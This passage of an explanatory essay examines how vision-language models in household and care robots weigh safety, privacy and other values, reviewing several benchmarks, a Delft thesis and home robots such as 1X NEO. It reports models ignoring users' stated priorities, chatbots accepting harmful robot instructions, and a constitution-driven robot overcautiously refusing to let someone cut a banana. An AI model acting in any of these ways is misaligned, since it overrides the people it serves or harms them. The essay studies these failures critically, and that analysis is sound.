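AI models generated nearly all of this material. Han and colleagues began with real World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries and used language models to generate a household situation around each one. The models generated possible actions, using the eight values for human-robot interaction and the ten norms from Li and colleagues' survey as starting points. They then described how each affected person would react to each action, and derived the action's value from those reactions. An image generator drew the scene. Automatic filters and then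 about 30 hours of checking by one author cut the 16,000 planned scenes to 8,707.

Han and colleagues had ten VLMs pick the most appropriate action in each scene, five times over with the options in different orders. They summarised the choices with the Bradley-Terry score, a way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Here the competitors are values. If a model picks an action that serves safety over one that serves privacy and another that serves efficiency, safety wins two matches, and privacy and efficiency don't play each other. The method gives each value a positive strength *w*, so that

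P(value i beats value j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety has a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, safety wins three-quarters of their matches. A value's score is the natural logarithm of its strength minus the average logarithm for all the values, so the average score is zero. A gap of 1.1 between two scores means odds of about three to one in favor of the higher-scoring value.

Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored high across the models, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low. Actions that serve safety outnumber those that serve privacy in the dataset, 27% to 8%, but this alone wouldn't produce the gap in scores. If a model guessed in a scene with three safety actions and one privacy action, it would pick a safety action three times in four, and safety would win one match against privacy each time. It would pick the privacy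 action one time in four, and privacy would win three matches, so each value would average 0.75 wins.

It is harder to say whether the models chose badly. Han and colleagues find the low privacy scores concerning because surveys show that people worry about privacy around household robots. But they don't compare the models' choices with people's choices in the same scenes, and many of the scenes may have involved only a slight loss of privacy. A model that chose to dry a wet floor rather than turn its camera away from a letter would get a lower privacy score, even though most people would probably agree with its choice.

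The score is also a poor measure of sensitivity to context, because it gives each value a single strength for all scenes. One model might always put safety first beside a wet floor and privacy first at a bathroom door, while another might choose between them at random in both places. If the two kinds of scene were equally common, both models would get the same scores.

### Telling the model which value to put first

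A default preference would matter less if Anna could change it by telling the robot to put her privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this by naming a value in the prompt and checking whether the model picked an action that served it. The prompt named the value the model already favoured in that scene in the "matched" cases, and a different value in the "conflicting" cases. The last column gives results for conflicting cases in which the prompt used a detailed value written for that scene, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", instead of one of the ten general norms.

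| Model | Matched | Conflicting | Conflicting, detailed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% | 27.0% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% | 31.2% |
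| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% | 28.4% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% | 25.6% |

When the prompt names a general norm, random guessing would succeed in about 35% of the matched cases and 20% of the conflicting ones. So when the instruction conflicted with a model's usual choice, the model did about as well as random guessing, and six of the ten models did slightly worse.

The models did far better than chance in the matched cases, so they weren't simply guessing. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its usual choice would score 100% in those cases and 0% in the conflicting ones. A model would get the real averages, 73.9% and 19.3%, if it repeated its usual choice about half the time, guessed about 40% of the time and followed the instruction in the remaining 11%. Real models don't divide so neatly into three behaviours, but the calculation shows that a model scoring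 19% may follow the instruction much less often than its score suggests.

To check whether the models fail because they don't know which action serves which value, Han and colleagues asked them to name the value behind each action. The models followed instructions better when they had answered this correctly, but they still succeeded in only 15.9% to 29.3% of the conflicting cases. A model that can label an action "privacy" may still not choose it when someone asks for privacy, so asking a robot about values is not enough to test how it will act.

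All ten models did better with detailed values, by 2.5 to 8.1 percentage points. This may be partly because the detailed label came from reactions to the action itself, so the label and the action often share words. Still, the result suggests that Anna would do better to say "don't mention my pills when I have visitors" than "put privacy first".

Training helped far more than wording. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, training it further to pick the action for a named value. On scenes it had not seen, its success in conflicting cases rose from 17.96% to 77.80%. A small model can evidently learn to follow such instructions, at least when the scenes and labels come from the same generators. The benefit was smaller on a separate test, in which the model picks a written reply that expresses a given value. Its accuracy there rose only from 47.98% to 53.50%.

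A robot that reliably follows such instructions does so no matter who gives them. One of the ten norms is loyalty, defined as maximising the owner's interests. If the father's employer had supplied the robot, a well-trained planner instructed to put loyalty first might tell the manager about the therapist.

### What the test leaves out

Most of the ten models have between two and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues chose them because robotics researchers use them, and left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They considered Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 but couldn't include it because of cost and limited access. Larger models may follow a named value much better or have different defaults, but these results don't show whether they do. The study also didn't use a physical robot,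 on which a planner would have to deal with blurred images and failed movements as well.

Two of the design choices matter most for a robot like Anna's. The instructions for generating actions forbid "an umbrella action that tries to satisfy all competing values at once", so that every option keeps a real trade-off. The message to the wristband is close to such an action. Each action also has only one value label. If an action protects both Anna's health and her privacy but is labelled only "safety", a model that picks it when told to put privacy first gets no credit. The test therefore measures how models choose between sacrifices, not whether they can find a way to avoid one, as a good carer often would.

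The other choice, made in the instructions for writing scenes, is to exclude any scene that is hard only because of an invisible preference, a private memory or an earlier agreement. That is sensible for a test built around pictures, but the father's case is hard for exactly this kind of reason. He spoke in confidence, and the manager at the door looks like any other visitor. Because RobotValues leaves out such cases, a good score on it would be little evidence that a model can be discreet.

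### How much the situation changes the choice

Han and colleagues also ran the default test with parts of the input missing. The models got the text without the image, the image without the background text, or only the list of actions. If a model's preferences stay the same when it has only the list, they probably come from the wording of the options and depend little on the water or the woman.

However, the comparison uses rankings of values, which can stay the same while individual choices change. If the image led a model to switch from safety to privacy in 500 scenes and from privacy to safety in 500 others, it would change 1,000 decisions but hardly affect the ranking. To find out how much context matters, one would have to count the scenes in which the choice changed, then assess whether it should have changed in each.

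A method from Google DeepMind could supply better test cases. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called ASIMOV, partly from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. To make its questions harder, they had a language model add a statement to the situation that should reverse the right answer. One question is whether to drive a mower across a steep, slippery slope or up and down it, and the harder version adds facts about the mower's roll-over protection and traction. A designer could give a robot both versions of each question and count how often its answer changes when it should. For Anna's robot, the added statement might be that the neighbour is her district nurse.

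ASIMOV also contains pairs of cases that differ only in the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but is alarming for a robot butler clearing the dining table. These cases are easier than value conflicts because nearly everyone agrees on the answer once they know the job.

### Tests of privacy and social norms

In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested language models for use in robots, including several larger ones. Their benchmark, EAPrivacy, covers the handling of sensitive objects, changes in the surroundings, tasks with a privacy constraint, and conflicts between privacy and important social norms.

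In the scenarios with changing surroundings, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 59% of the time. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task first in up to 86% of cases. That is the worst result, and the typical one may be much lower, but it fits the low privacy scores in RobotValues. If Anna asked a robot using one of these models to tidy her desk without going through her letters, it might go through them anyway.

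In the clashes with social norms, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error, disregarding the norm more than 15% of the time even though the stakes were high. In Anna's home, this would be like not telling a paramedic about her prescriptions. A general instruction to care more about privacy might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. All three models have successors, which may do better on both.

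*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks at social norms that conflict in physical situations. In one example, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and you could keep your distance, following a norm of safety, or help, following a norm of cooperation. A vision-language model has to choose the most appropriate action and the justification for it, and pick out all the actions that would be socially sensible.

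The last of these tasks suits value conflicts well. Comforting the crying woman and drying the floor may both be sensible, while vacuuming around her is not. A test with one correct answer scores the second-best action and the vacuuming as equally wrong. Asking a model to choose a justification adds only limited information, because it may recognise a good reason on a list but have picked its action for a different one.

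### Rules in plain English

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots obey three laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build in those laws because the laws "are in English". A VLM can take rules in English, so engineers can now put a set of rules, which Sermanet and colleagues call a constitution, in front of every prompt. A constitution is attractive for a family or a care home because people can read and change it, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a model.

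Most of the constitutions were generated from pictures. Given an ordinary photograph of a home or office, a VLM proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The VLM then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. A further step merged thousands of these rules into a shorter list.

In the next step, a language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, a robot that may never injure a human would have to refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amendment tells it to minimise harm. Moral philosophers would call the new clause a defeater. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules had become general and wordy. The process recalls the argument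 about whether morality has principles. Dancy would have expected the list of exceptions to keep growing, while generalists could point out that the amended rules converged on a few broad ideas.

They tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, by comparing its verdicts on instructions with people's. Without a constitution, its verdicts matched people's 83.6% of the time. With the constitution they rank highest, they matched 87.7% of the time. That constitution has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person, amended once, did slightly better, at 88.8%. Some constitutions reduced agreement, including a list of 32 generated rules, which lowered it to 79.1%.

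The long constitution came first because the ranking also counts a second test, which prompts the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. On that test the long constitution still scored 80.9%, while the short one fell to 61.3%. The long constitution's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of its results on the two tests. Detailed rules therefore seem to protect people mainly when something has corrupted the model, and to add little to its judgement otherwise.

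These scores measure agreement about whether a single instruction is undesirable, not what a robot does when two of its rules conflict. One of the shorter generated constitutions tells the robot to share relevant information or reminders "when appropriate", and also to respect the privacy of others. Both rules apply in Anna's kitchen at four o'clock on Tuesday, and the robot has to judge what is appropriate to share while the neighbour is there. Sermanet and colleagues leave resolving such conflicts to future work, and say that interpreting a constitution requires common sense. In a live trial, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

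### Facts that should make no difference

Azeem and colleagues found cases where a single extra fact about a person made a model's choice worse, although most of this discussion assumes that a robot chooses better the more it knows about people. The researchers wrote prompts for robot tasks, inserted descriptions such as "a blind person" or "a German person", and compared the probabilities that two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, gave to each option.

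GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed when deciding how far a factory robot should rely on them. It predicted that teenagers and people with ADHD would have dirty rooms. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it preferred a non-disabled person in nearly every comparison, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B kept its distance from Jewish people. The models also treated "Gypsy" and "Romani" differently, although both words refer to the same group.

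Both models are old, and their successors may avoid the cruder stereotypes, but they would still need to use a personal fact for one choice without letting it bias others. If Kim is hard of hearing, Lily should speak louder but shouldn't trust her less. A rule-based robot can use the fact only to set its volume. A VLM processes all its input together, so the same words can affect its choice of volume, distance and tone. Leaving the fact out of the prompt would stop the bias but would also stop Lily from speaking louder. For some traits it wouldn't stop the bias, because a wheelchair or a headscarf is visible in the camera image.

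Azeem and colleagues also asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether various robot tasks were acceptable. All four accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, which would be cruel unless the owner had asked for it. All four rejected a prompt that named "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph the shower room every 15 minutes. The models apparently detected wrongdoing more easily when the prompt named it, but people who misuse a robot rarely name what they are doing.

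Some instructions can't be judged from their wording. In one, the robot has to bring someone a photo and promise that all will be safe once they hand over $200. That looks like blackmail in an office but could be a sale in an art gallery. Azeem and colleagues found all four models unsafe, but they count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, so their result doesn't show how often a household would encounter such a failure. More encouragingly, the chatbots' errors fell from about a fifth of the tasks to about an eighth when they were prompted to rate a task's acceptability as well as its difficulty. Each version was run only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

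### Learning values from what people do

Engineers can have a robot learn values or rules from people instead of specifying them by hand. In the most common method, people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Engineers train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the main model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have used this approach for driving and handling objects as well as for text. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain people's actions.

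The same behaviour can have several explanations. If Anna's daughter never mentions the pills while the neighbour is there, she may be protecting her mother's privacy, or the neighbour may leave before four. Similarly, the person who switches off the light may be doing it so the baby can sleep. A robot that wrongly infers a wish to save energy will keep the lights off even when the baby is awake and someone is looking for the stairs.

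Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz object that this way of learning misses norms. Behaviour shows what people do, but norms concern what they ought to do, including in situations that haven't come up. If care home staff call out residents' medicines along the corridor, a robot learning from them would do the same, and it couldn't discover from their behaviour that they shouldn't. If nobody in Anna's family has ever read her letters, the robot can't tell whether reading them is forbidden or nobody was interested. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz favour combining learning with explicit norms. Anna could then tell the robot not to read her letters, and it could learn from experience how loudly she likes it to speak.

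## What must be built into the robot, and what should be left to people?

If Anna tells her robot not to read her letters, she makes the moral decision and the robot only has to recognise a letter. Some ethicists would leave all moral decisions to people. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) find no good reason to build artificial moral agents. They use the term for robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without a person's input at the time.

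They point out that a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A care home trains its therapy dog to be safe around residents and doesn't expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that monitors emergency calls, alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. When machines can hurt people, engineers add safety features, such as the sensor in a lift door, or restrict where the machines are used, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

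This approach would suit Anna quite well. A wristband or a pill dispenser by her bed can remind her privately, no matter who is in the kitchen, so no machine has to judge whether the neighbour may hear. Designers should look for solutions like this before they give a robot a value-based choice to make.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan think some machines need more than safety, though a toaster does not. A robot built only for safety won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't help someone who has fallen in. Safety alone also doesn't determine whom a robot should help first when two people are in danger. If a patient refuses her medicine, a robot that considers only safety will keep pressing her to take it. In such cases, Formosa and Ryan want the robot to weigh the values itself if a person can't take over the decision, or if handing it over would be too slow or inappropriate.

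A broader argument applies to simpler robots too. A robot that announces every pill at four o'clock does no moral reasoning, but it still compromises Anna's privacy whenever she has company. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer, correctly, that its designer made that choice, and a fixed choice is easier to inspect and makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But the designer made it for every afternoon, without knowing about the neighbour. The disagreement is about how much of the decision can wait until a person or the robot knows who is in the room.

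Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the example of an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. Leaving out moral reasoning doesn't avoid the question, even if the difficulty makes waiting look sensible, because the robot must still either fetch the glass or not. Formosa and Ryan reply that a relative would usually fetch it out of respect for the person's choice, though it depends on how drunk she is. The robot could learn most of that answer by asking her in advance.

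Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also propose a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. They worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. The Ghent experiment, in which a script alone made a robot seem value-aware, suggests this worry is justified. Banning such claims needn't stop engineers from building the safeguards. In a joint response to the critique, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish machines designed to avoid unethical consequences from machines explicitly designed to behave ethically. A robot that can't upload bathroom video is the first kind, and its maker can sell it without calling it moral.

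### Who should decide what

We can divide up the decisions by asking who has the necessary knowledge in time and who has to live with the result. The maker knows what the robot can do and which outcomes would be wrong in almost any home, such as sending out film of someone in the bath without their consent. It should prevent those outcomes with built-in limits that no owner can switch off. Anna knows whether she minds her neighbour hearing about her pills, and the maker doesn't, so Anna should set that priority. The neighbour should also have a say in what the robot stores about her. Neither the maker nor Anna knows who will be in the kitchen next Tuesday, but the robot will be there, so it has to apply the limits and priorities to what it finds.

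This leaves the robot with mostly factual questions, such as whether the pill is urgent and whether anyone can overhear. It still has to interpret some instructions. If Anna says "not in front of visitors", the robot has to work out whether that includes the district nurse. It can ask Anna once and store the answer.

When the robot can't ask a person, it needs a cautious default. Each kind of task needs its own, because staying silent isn't safe when a pill is urgent. For a heart drug, the robot might send a message to Anna's wristband, speak to her if she doesn't respond, and then call her daughter.

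A separate program, like the supervising layer in VALAWAI's plan, should block any proposed action that breaks one of the robot's limits. A prompt can't reliably enforce these limits, because vision-language models often fail to follow a value named in the prompt.

Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a robot's ethical settings. Recent Korean surveys suggest that the choice matters. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community most often wanted help with emergencies and safety. The most popular single item was a safety check during bathing or bathroom use, at 32.7%. In a separate survey, 115 nursing-home workers most wanted help with moving people, which is also their heaviest work. A care home that asked only its staff might buy a good lifting robot without finding out whether residents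 want bathroom safety checks. The surveys used different groups in different settings, so they don't show that residents and staff of the same home would disagree.

Another risk is that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them, as Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously but see it as a reason to be careful about which tasks a robot takes over. If the robot always decides when to tell Anna's daughter about a missed pill, mother and daughter may never discuss what Anna wants her to know. Making them set the priority together ensures they discuss it, though it means an awkward hour when the robot arrives.

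This division is a proposed design that has not been tested. One of its weakest points is translating what people want into what the software does.

### A Delft attempt to put care values into code

Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, studied that step for his graduation project at Delft. He worked at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics firm with a background in nuclear technology and remote control. The robot, a wheeled TIAGo with arms, had to carry goods or waste along corridors without disturbing the people in them. He started from van Wynsberghe's care-centred design method and found three places where it broke down.

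One was vocabulary, since engineers and nurses used the same words for different things. Landuyt reports interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, though he describes only four engineers in detail, and some of the care-side material came from interviews by project partners. A nurse recognised responsiveness when patients started talking back, while an engineer's example was a button that clicks when pressed. To connect these meanings, Landuyt used a values hierarchy, like the one that linked Kim's privacy to a list of people who may see her heart rate.

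| Value | What care staff meant by it | Norm for the robot | Technical requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The patient feels acknowledged | Its movements show where it is going | Plan paths that signal its intention |
| Attentiveness | Noticing needs from body language | Some things it senses matter more than others | Tell people apart from obstacles and give them priority |
| Justice | Not excluding older people | Share burdens fairly | Adjust behaviour to the setting |

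The last column gives engineers something to build, but it omits much of what the values cover. For example, a patient can see exactly where the robot is heading and still feel that it has ignored her. The hierarchy also leaves out three of the six values Landuyt found in the interviews.

The second breakdown came during programming. Van Wynsberghe's method goes from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no step for building it. One engineer recalled that during technical work "you don't really think about [the values] that much". The team also adapted existing programs, which already contained other people's choices.

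The program that was meant to make the robot considerate shows how this happens. Every 0.05 seconds, it generates 250 possible paths, looks three seconds ahead along each, and gives each a cost:

cost = w(goal) × goal term + w(safety) × obstacle term + w(social) × momentum term

The momentum term penalises the robot for switching the side on which it passes a person, so people can tell early which way it will go. Landuyt found that the code he inherited fixed the weight on keeping to one side at −11.0 (negative because lowering the cost function rewards the robot) and the weight on progress towards the goal at 2.0, so changing either meant editing the program.

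He concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. That doesn't follow, because a weight's effect depends on the size of the term it multiplies. If two paths differ by 0.1 on the momentum term, which has a weight of 11, and by 1 on the goal term, which has a weight of 2, their contributions differ by 1.1 and 2.0, so progress counts for more. The constants also fit poorly with his claim that standard tools push robots towards efficiency, since if anything they favoured politeness. His better point is that nobody at the company had chosen them. His remedy was a written procedure for engineers to record such trade-offs as they build.

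Some of the trade-offs were deliberate. TIAGo can slide sideways, which is efficient but gives people no sign of where it will go next. Landuyt made it turn before moving and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second.

The third problem appeared when 20 people, including care workers, managers and engineers, compared videos of a robot running this program with videos of one running a standard program. In a busy hallway and a narrow passage, people from hospitals preferred the standard robot, which kept to its lane, and often called the new one erratic or inefficient. People from care homes preferred the new robot, which moved aside, and thought the standard one was failing to respond to residents when it stopped and waited. In an emergency, both groups preferred the new robot because it cleared the way.

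These groups differed in who was in them as well as where they came from, and 20 is a small number to divide between them. Still, the result is a reason not to test a robot in one institution and sell it to another. The choice of measurement also matters. The new program was much smoother, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3 to 4 m/s³ in the hallway and the passage, compared with 12 to 14 for the standard one. But it often came within 45 centimetres of people, which Landuyt counts as intimate space. Engineers might therefore disagree about which program is more considerate if one measured only smoothness and another only distance.

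To deal with this, Landuyt wrote separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes. In a table, he recommends small safety margins for hospitals and large ones for care homes, but later he recommends the reverse, so an engineer following the thesis would not know how much room to leave around a resident. In the hospital guideline, he also recommends an average speed above 0.8 metres per second, twice the maximum he had set for the new program.

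Landuyt argues that engineers lack moral skill (tools for turning values into designs) rather than moral will. The four engineers said they wanted to help patients, but this is weak evidence of moral will, since most people would say the same when a colleague interviews them about ethics. His evidence that the new tools helped comes mainly from watching meetings, where engineers who had been silent about written requirements began to debate a diagram of the process. This makes the diagram worth trying elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the diagram led the company to build a better robot.

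### Requirements and what they cost

A robot should sense no more than its tasks and the values at stake require, since the sensing itself can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. To avoid collisions, TIAGo uses a laser that scans a flat slice of the room about 20 centimetres above the floor. The laser can detect legs but can't recognise a face or read a letter. By contrast, the Chinese company UBTech says its U1 companion humanoids recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Even if that figure holds in people's homes, a robot that made 50 such readings a day could get up to five wrong. A robot that only gives reminders doesn't need to read emotions. But a robot that can't read faces may carry on with its chores while Anna's neighbour is in tears.

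The robot also needs a way to communicate privately, such as a wristband, a small screen or a quiet voice at close range. A loud medicine reminder isn't private, even if noise in general often doesn't matter in care homes because many residents hear badly, as one roboticist told Landuyt. A private channel costs money, needs charging and may not suit someone with poor eyesight or dementia.

The robot should get a person's consent before it stores a personal fact about them. If a daughter mentions her father's therapist, her father should decide whether the robot remembers it. When the robot deletes a fact, it must also delete any conclusions it drew from that fact. If it erases "sees a therapist" but keeps "drives to the clinic every Thursday", it still holds much of the same information. Under these rules, the robot will ask more questions and sometimes forget useful things, such as an allergy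 that a guest mentioned on the last visit.

People should be able to read and change the priorities the robot works from, which nobody could do with the −11.0 in the Delft code. Another advantage of specific instructions over a slider marked "privacy" is that Anna can tell whether the robot has obeyed them. But if Anna can change the settings, her son may be able to as well, so the robot should show her who changed what and when. People may also leave complicated settings unused. In the Korean survey of older people, the most common worry about the technology was that it would be hard to use (41.3%).

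When the robot explains a choice, it should name the value behind it. If it tells a woman "I brought the wine because it's your decision," her daughter can dispute that reason, which she couldn't do if the robot said only "request completed." The robot should give the full explanation only to people entitled to the facts in it.

A good explanation depends on a record made at the time of the decision. Dignum and colleagues use "responsibility" both for the role of the people who develop, sell and use a system and for the system's own capability to answer for its decisions and identify errors. For a robot, that capability can only mean keeping usable evidence, since it can't apologise sincerely or pay damages. A short entry would often do: "Tuesday, 16:00. Chance that Anna has company: 5%. Reminder not urgent. Spoke aloud." An engineer could see from this that the robot took her privacy into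 account but failed to detect the neighbour. If it had recorded a 90% chance of company and still spoken aloud, the fault would lie in its priorities. The log is also sensitive, so it needs an expiry date and a list of people who may read it.

Users need a way to stop the robot at any moment, but this should not let them override every protection. The father should be able to halt the robot in the hallway, but not make it repeat what his daughter told it in confidence. Bystanders also need a sign that the robot is recording and a way to refuse. A neighbour who says "don't record me" should be able to stop it from storing her face, but not switch off Anna's fall alarm.

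Makers should test robots by situation as well as by task. Suppose one question in 200 about the father comes from someone who shouldn't get an answer. A robot that tells everybody everything would pass 99.5% of a test built from typical questions. A better test would repeat the question and change the facts around it, such as who is asking. If the robot makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials of one situation, its error rate in that situation is probably below 1%, because a robot with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials. Testing 20 situations this way would take 6,000 trials.

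That many trials would probably require simulation, which has its own problems. In the Delft project, the standard simulator showed moving people on screen, but the robot's simulated sensors often didn't detect them, so Landuyt had to write extra software to supply their positions. A robot tested without that software might seem to handle corridors well because its sensors detected no people in them.

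Some effects appear only after months of use. In the Korean survey, 29.8% of the older people worried that a robot would mean fewer visitors. A care home could compare the number of visits before and after the robot arrives, and ask residents whether they still want what they chose on the first day. This takes staff time, and it's worth doing only if the home is prepared to change the robot's settings or return it.

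### Standards and law

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that makers who want the public to trust how they develop robots need standards and certification to justify that trust. Designers who follow BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design, look for ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, as well as physical ones. IEEE 7000, a standard from an international association of engineers, describes a process for finding out what stakeholders value and turning it into system requirements. Both can be applied to social robots, but both are voluntary, and neither determines whether Anna's privacy matters less than her taking her pill.

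The law is firmer on some narrow points. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a robot tutor that reads its pupils' moods, but not a companion robot that reads its owner's mood at home, where it may be on for far longer each day. The EU's Machinery Regulation also covers robots, but it mostly concerns physical safety, so a robot could comply with it and still tell the father's manager about the therapist.

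In July 2026, the U1 prompted the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation to issue an initiative on companion humanoids, amid calls for clear ethical boundaries. China Daily reports more than 13,361 advance orders for the U1 and says UBTech insists its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". The two bodies urge companies to use technology for good, but their initiative isn't a law, and a buyer couldn't rely on it to have a recording deleted.

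### Home robots on sale

NEO, 1X's home humanoid, is a useful test of these requirements because its maker has had to answer questions about privacy. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes at the end of the year. By late October, it was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). tecnoandroid.it's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* reports that the programmer John Carmack has suggested calling such machines remotely guided domestic services until they become independent.

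The table compares press accounts of 1X's arrangements, most of them company promises, with the requirements.

| Requirement | What 1X offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the user | The owner schedules each session and lets the operator in by voice or phone | Other people in the home may not have agreed |
| Protection of bystanders | The software blurs people, and lights on the robot's ears change colour during a session | Voices aren't blurred, and a guest may not know what the colour means |
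| Limited sensing | The owner can bar the robot from rooms | The robot can't do anything useful in those rooms |
| Consent to data use | Sharing data is optional | The owner's choice also covers data about family and guests |

SMARTmania reports that the company's own example of a job for an operator is preparing for a dinner with guests. If a guest arrives early, she may walk into a room where a stranger in California can see its contents and hear her talking. She could see an electrician and stop talking, but she can't see the operator. This weakens a common defence mentioned in BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, that people already give up some privacy when they let a cleaner or electrician in. Blurring the guest's face also doesn't hide a letter on the table from the father's therapist.

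Barring the robot from a room is a simple, strong limit, but it can also rule out help that people want. The older people in the Korean survey most wanted a safety check in the bathroom, one of the rooms where people least want cameras. A robot could wait outside the door, listen for a fall and ask whether everything was all right. It would need permission to go near the room without seeing into it, which an on-off setting for each room can't provide.

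Operator sessions also train the AI model that runs NEO, so that it needs less help next time. The company's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes this as a kind of social contract, in which early buyers provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. The guests at dinner haven't agreed to this. Deleting a video afterwards might not remove what the model learned from it, so consent should come before the session.

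Remote operation puts a person in charge, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want. The operator would probably understand the crying neighbour better than today's robot software does, but he doesn't know the family. To keep the father's therapy from the manager, he would have to be told that it is a secret, which would reveal it to one more person. It would be safer to let operators move the robot but not speak to visitors or open its memory.

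Owners can also steer NEO themselves, from anywhere in the world, with an app and a headset. A father at work could use this to check that he had turned off the oven, or to see who was in the house with his daughter. The lights should change colour when he is driving too, and his daughter should be able to bar the robot from her room, whoever is driving it.
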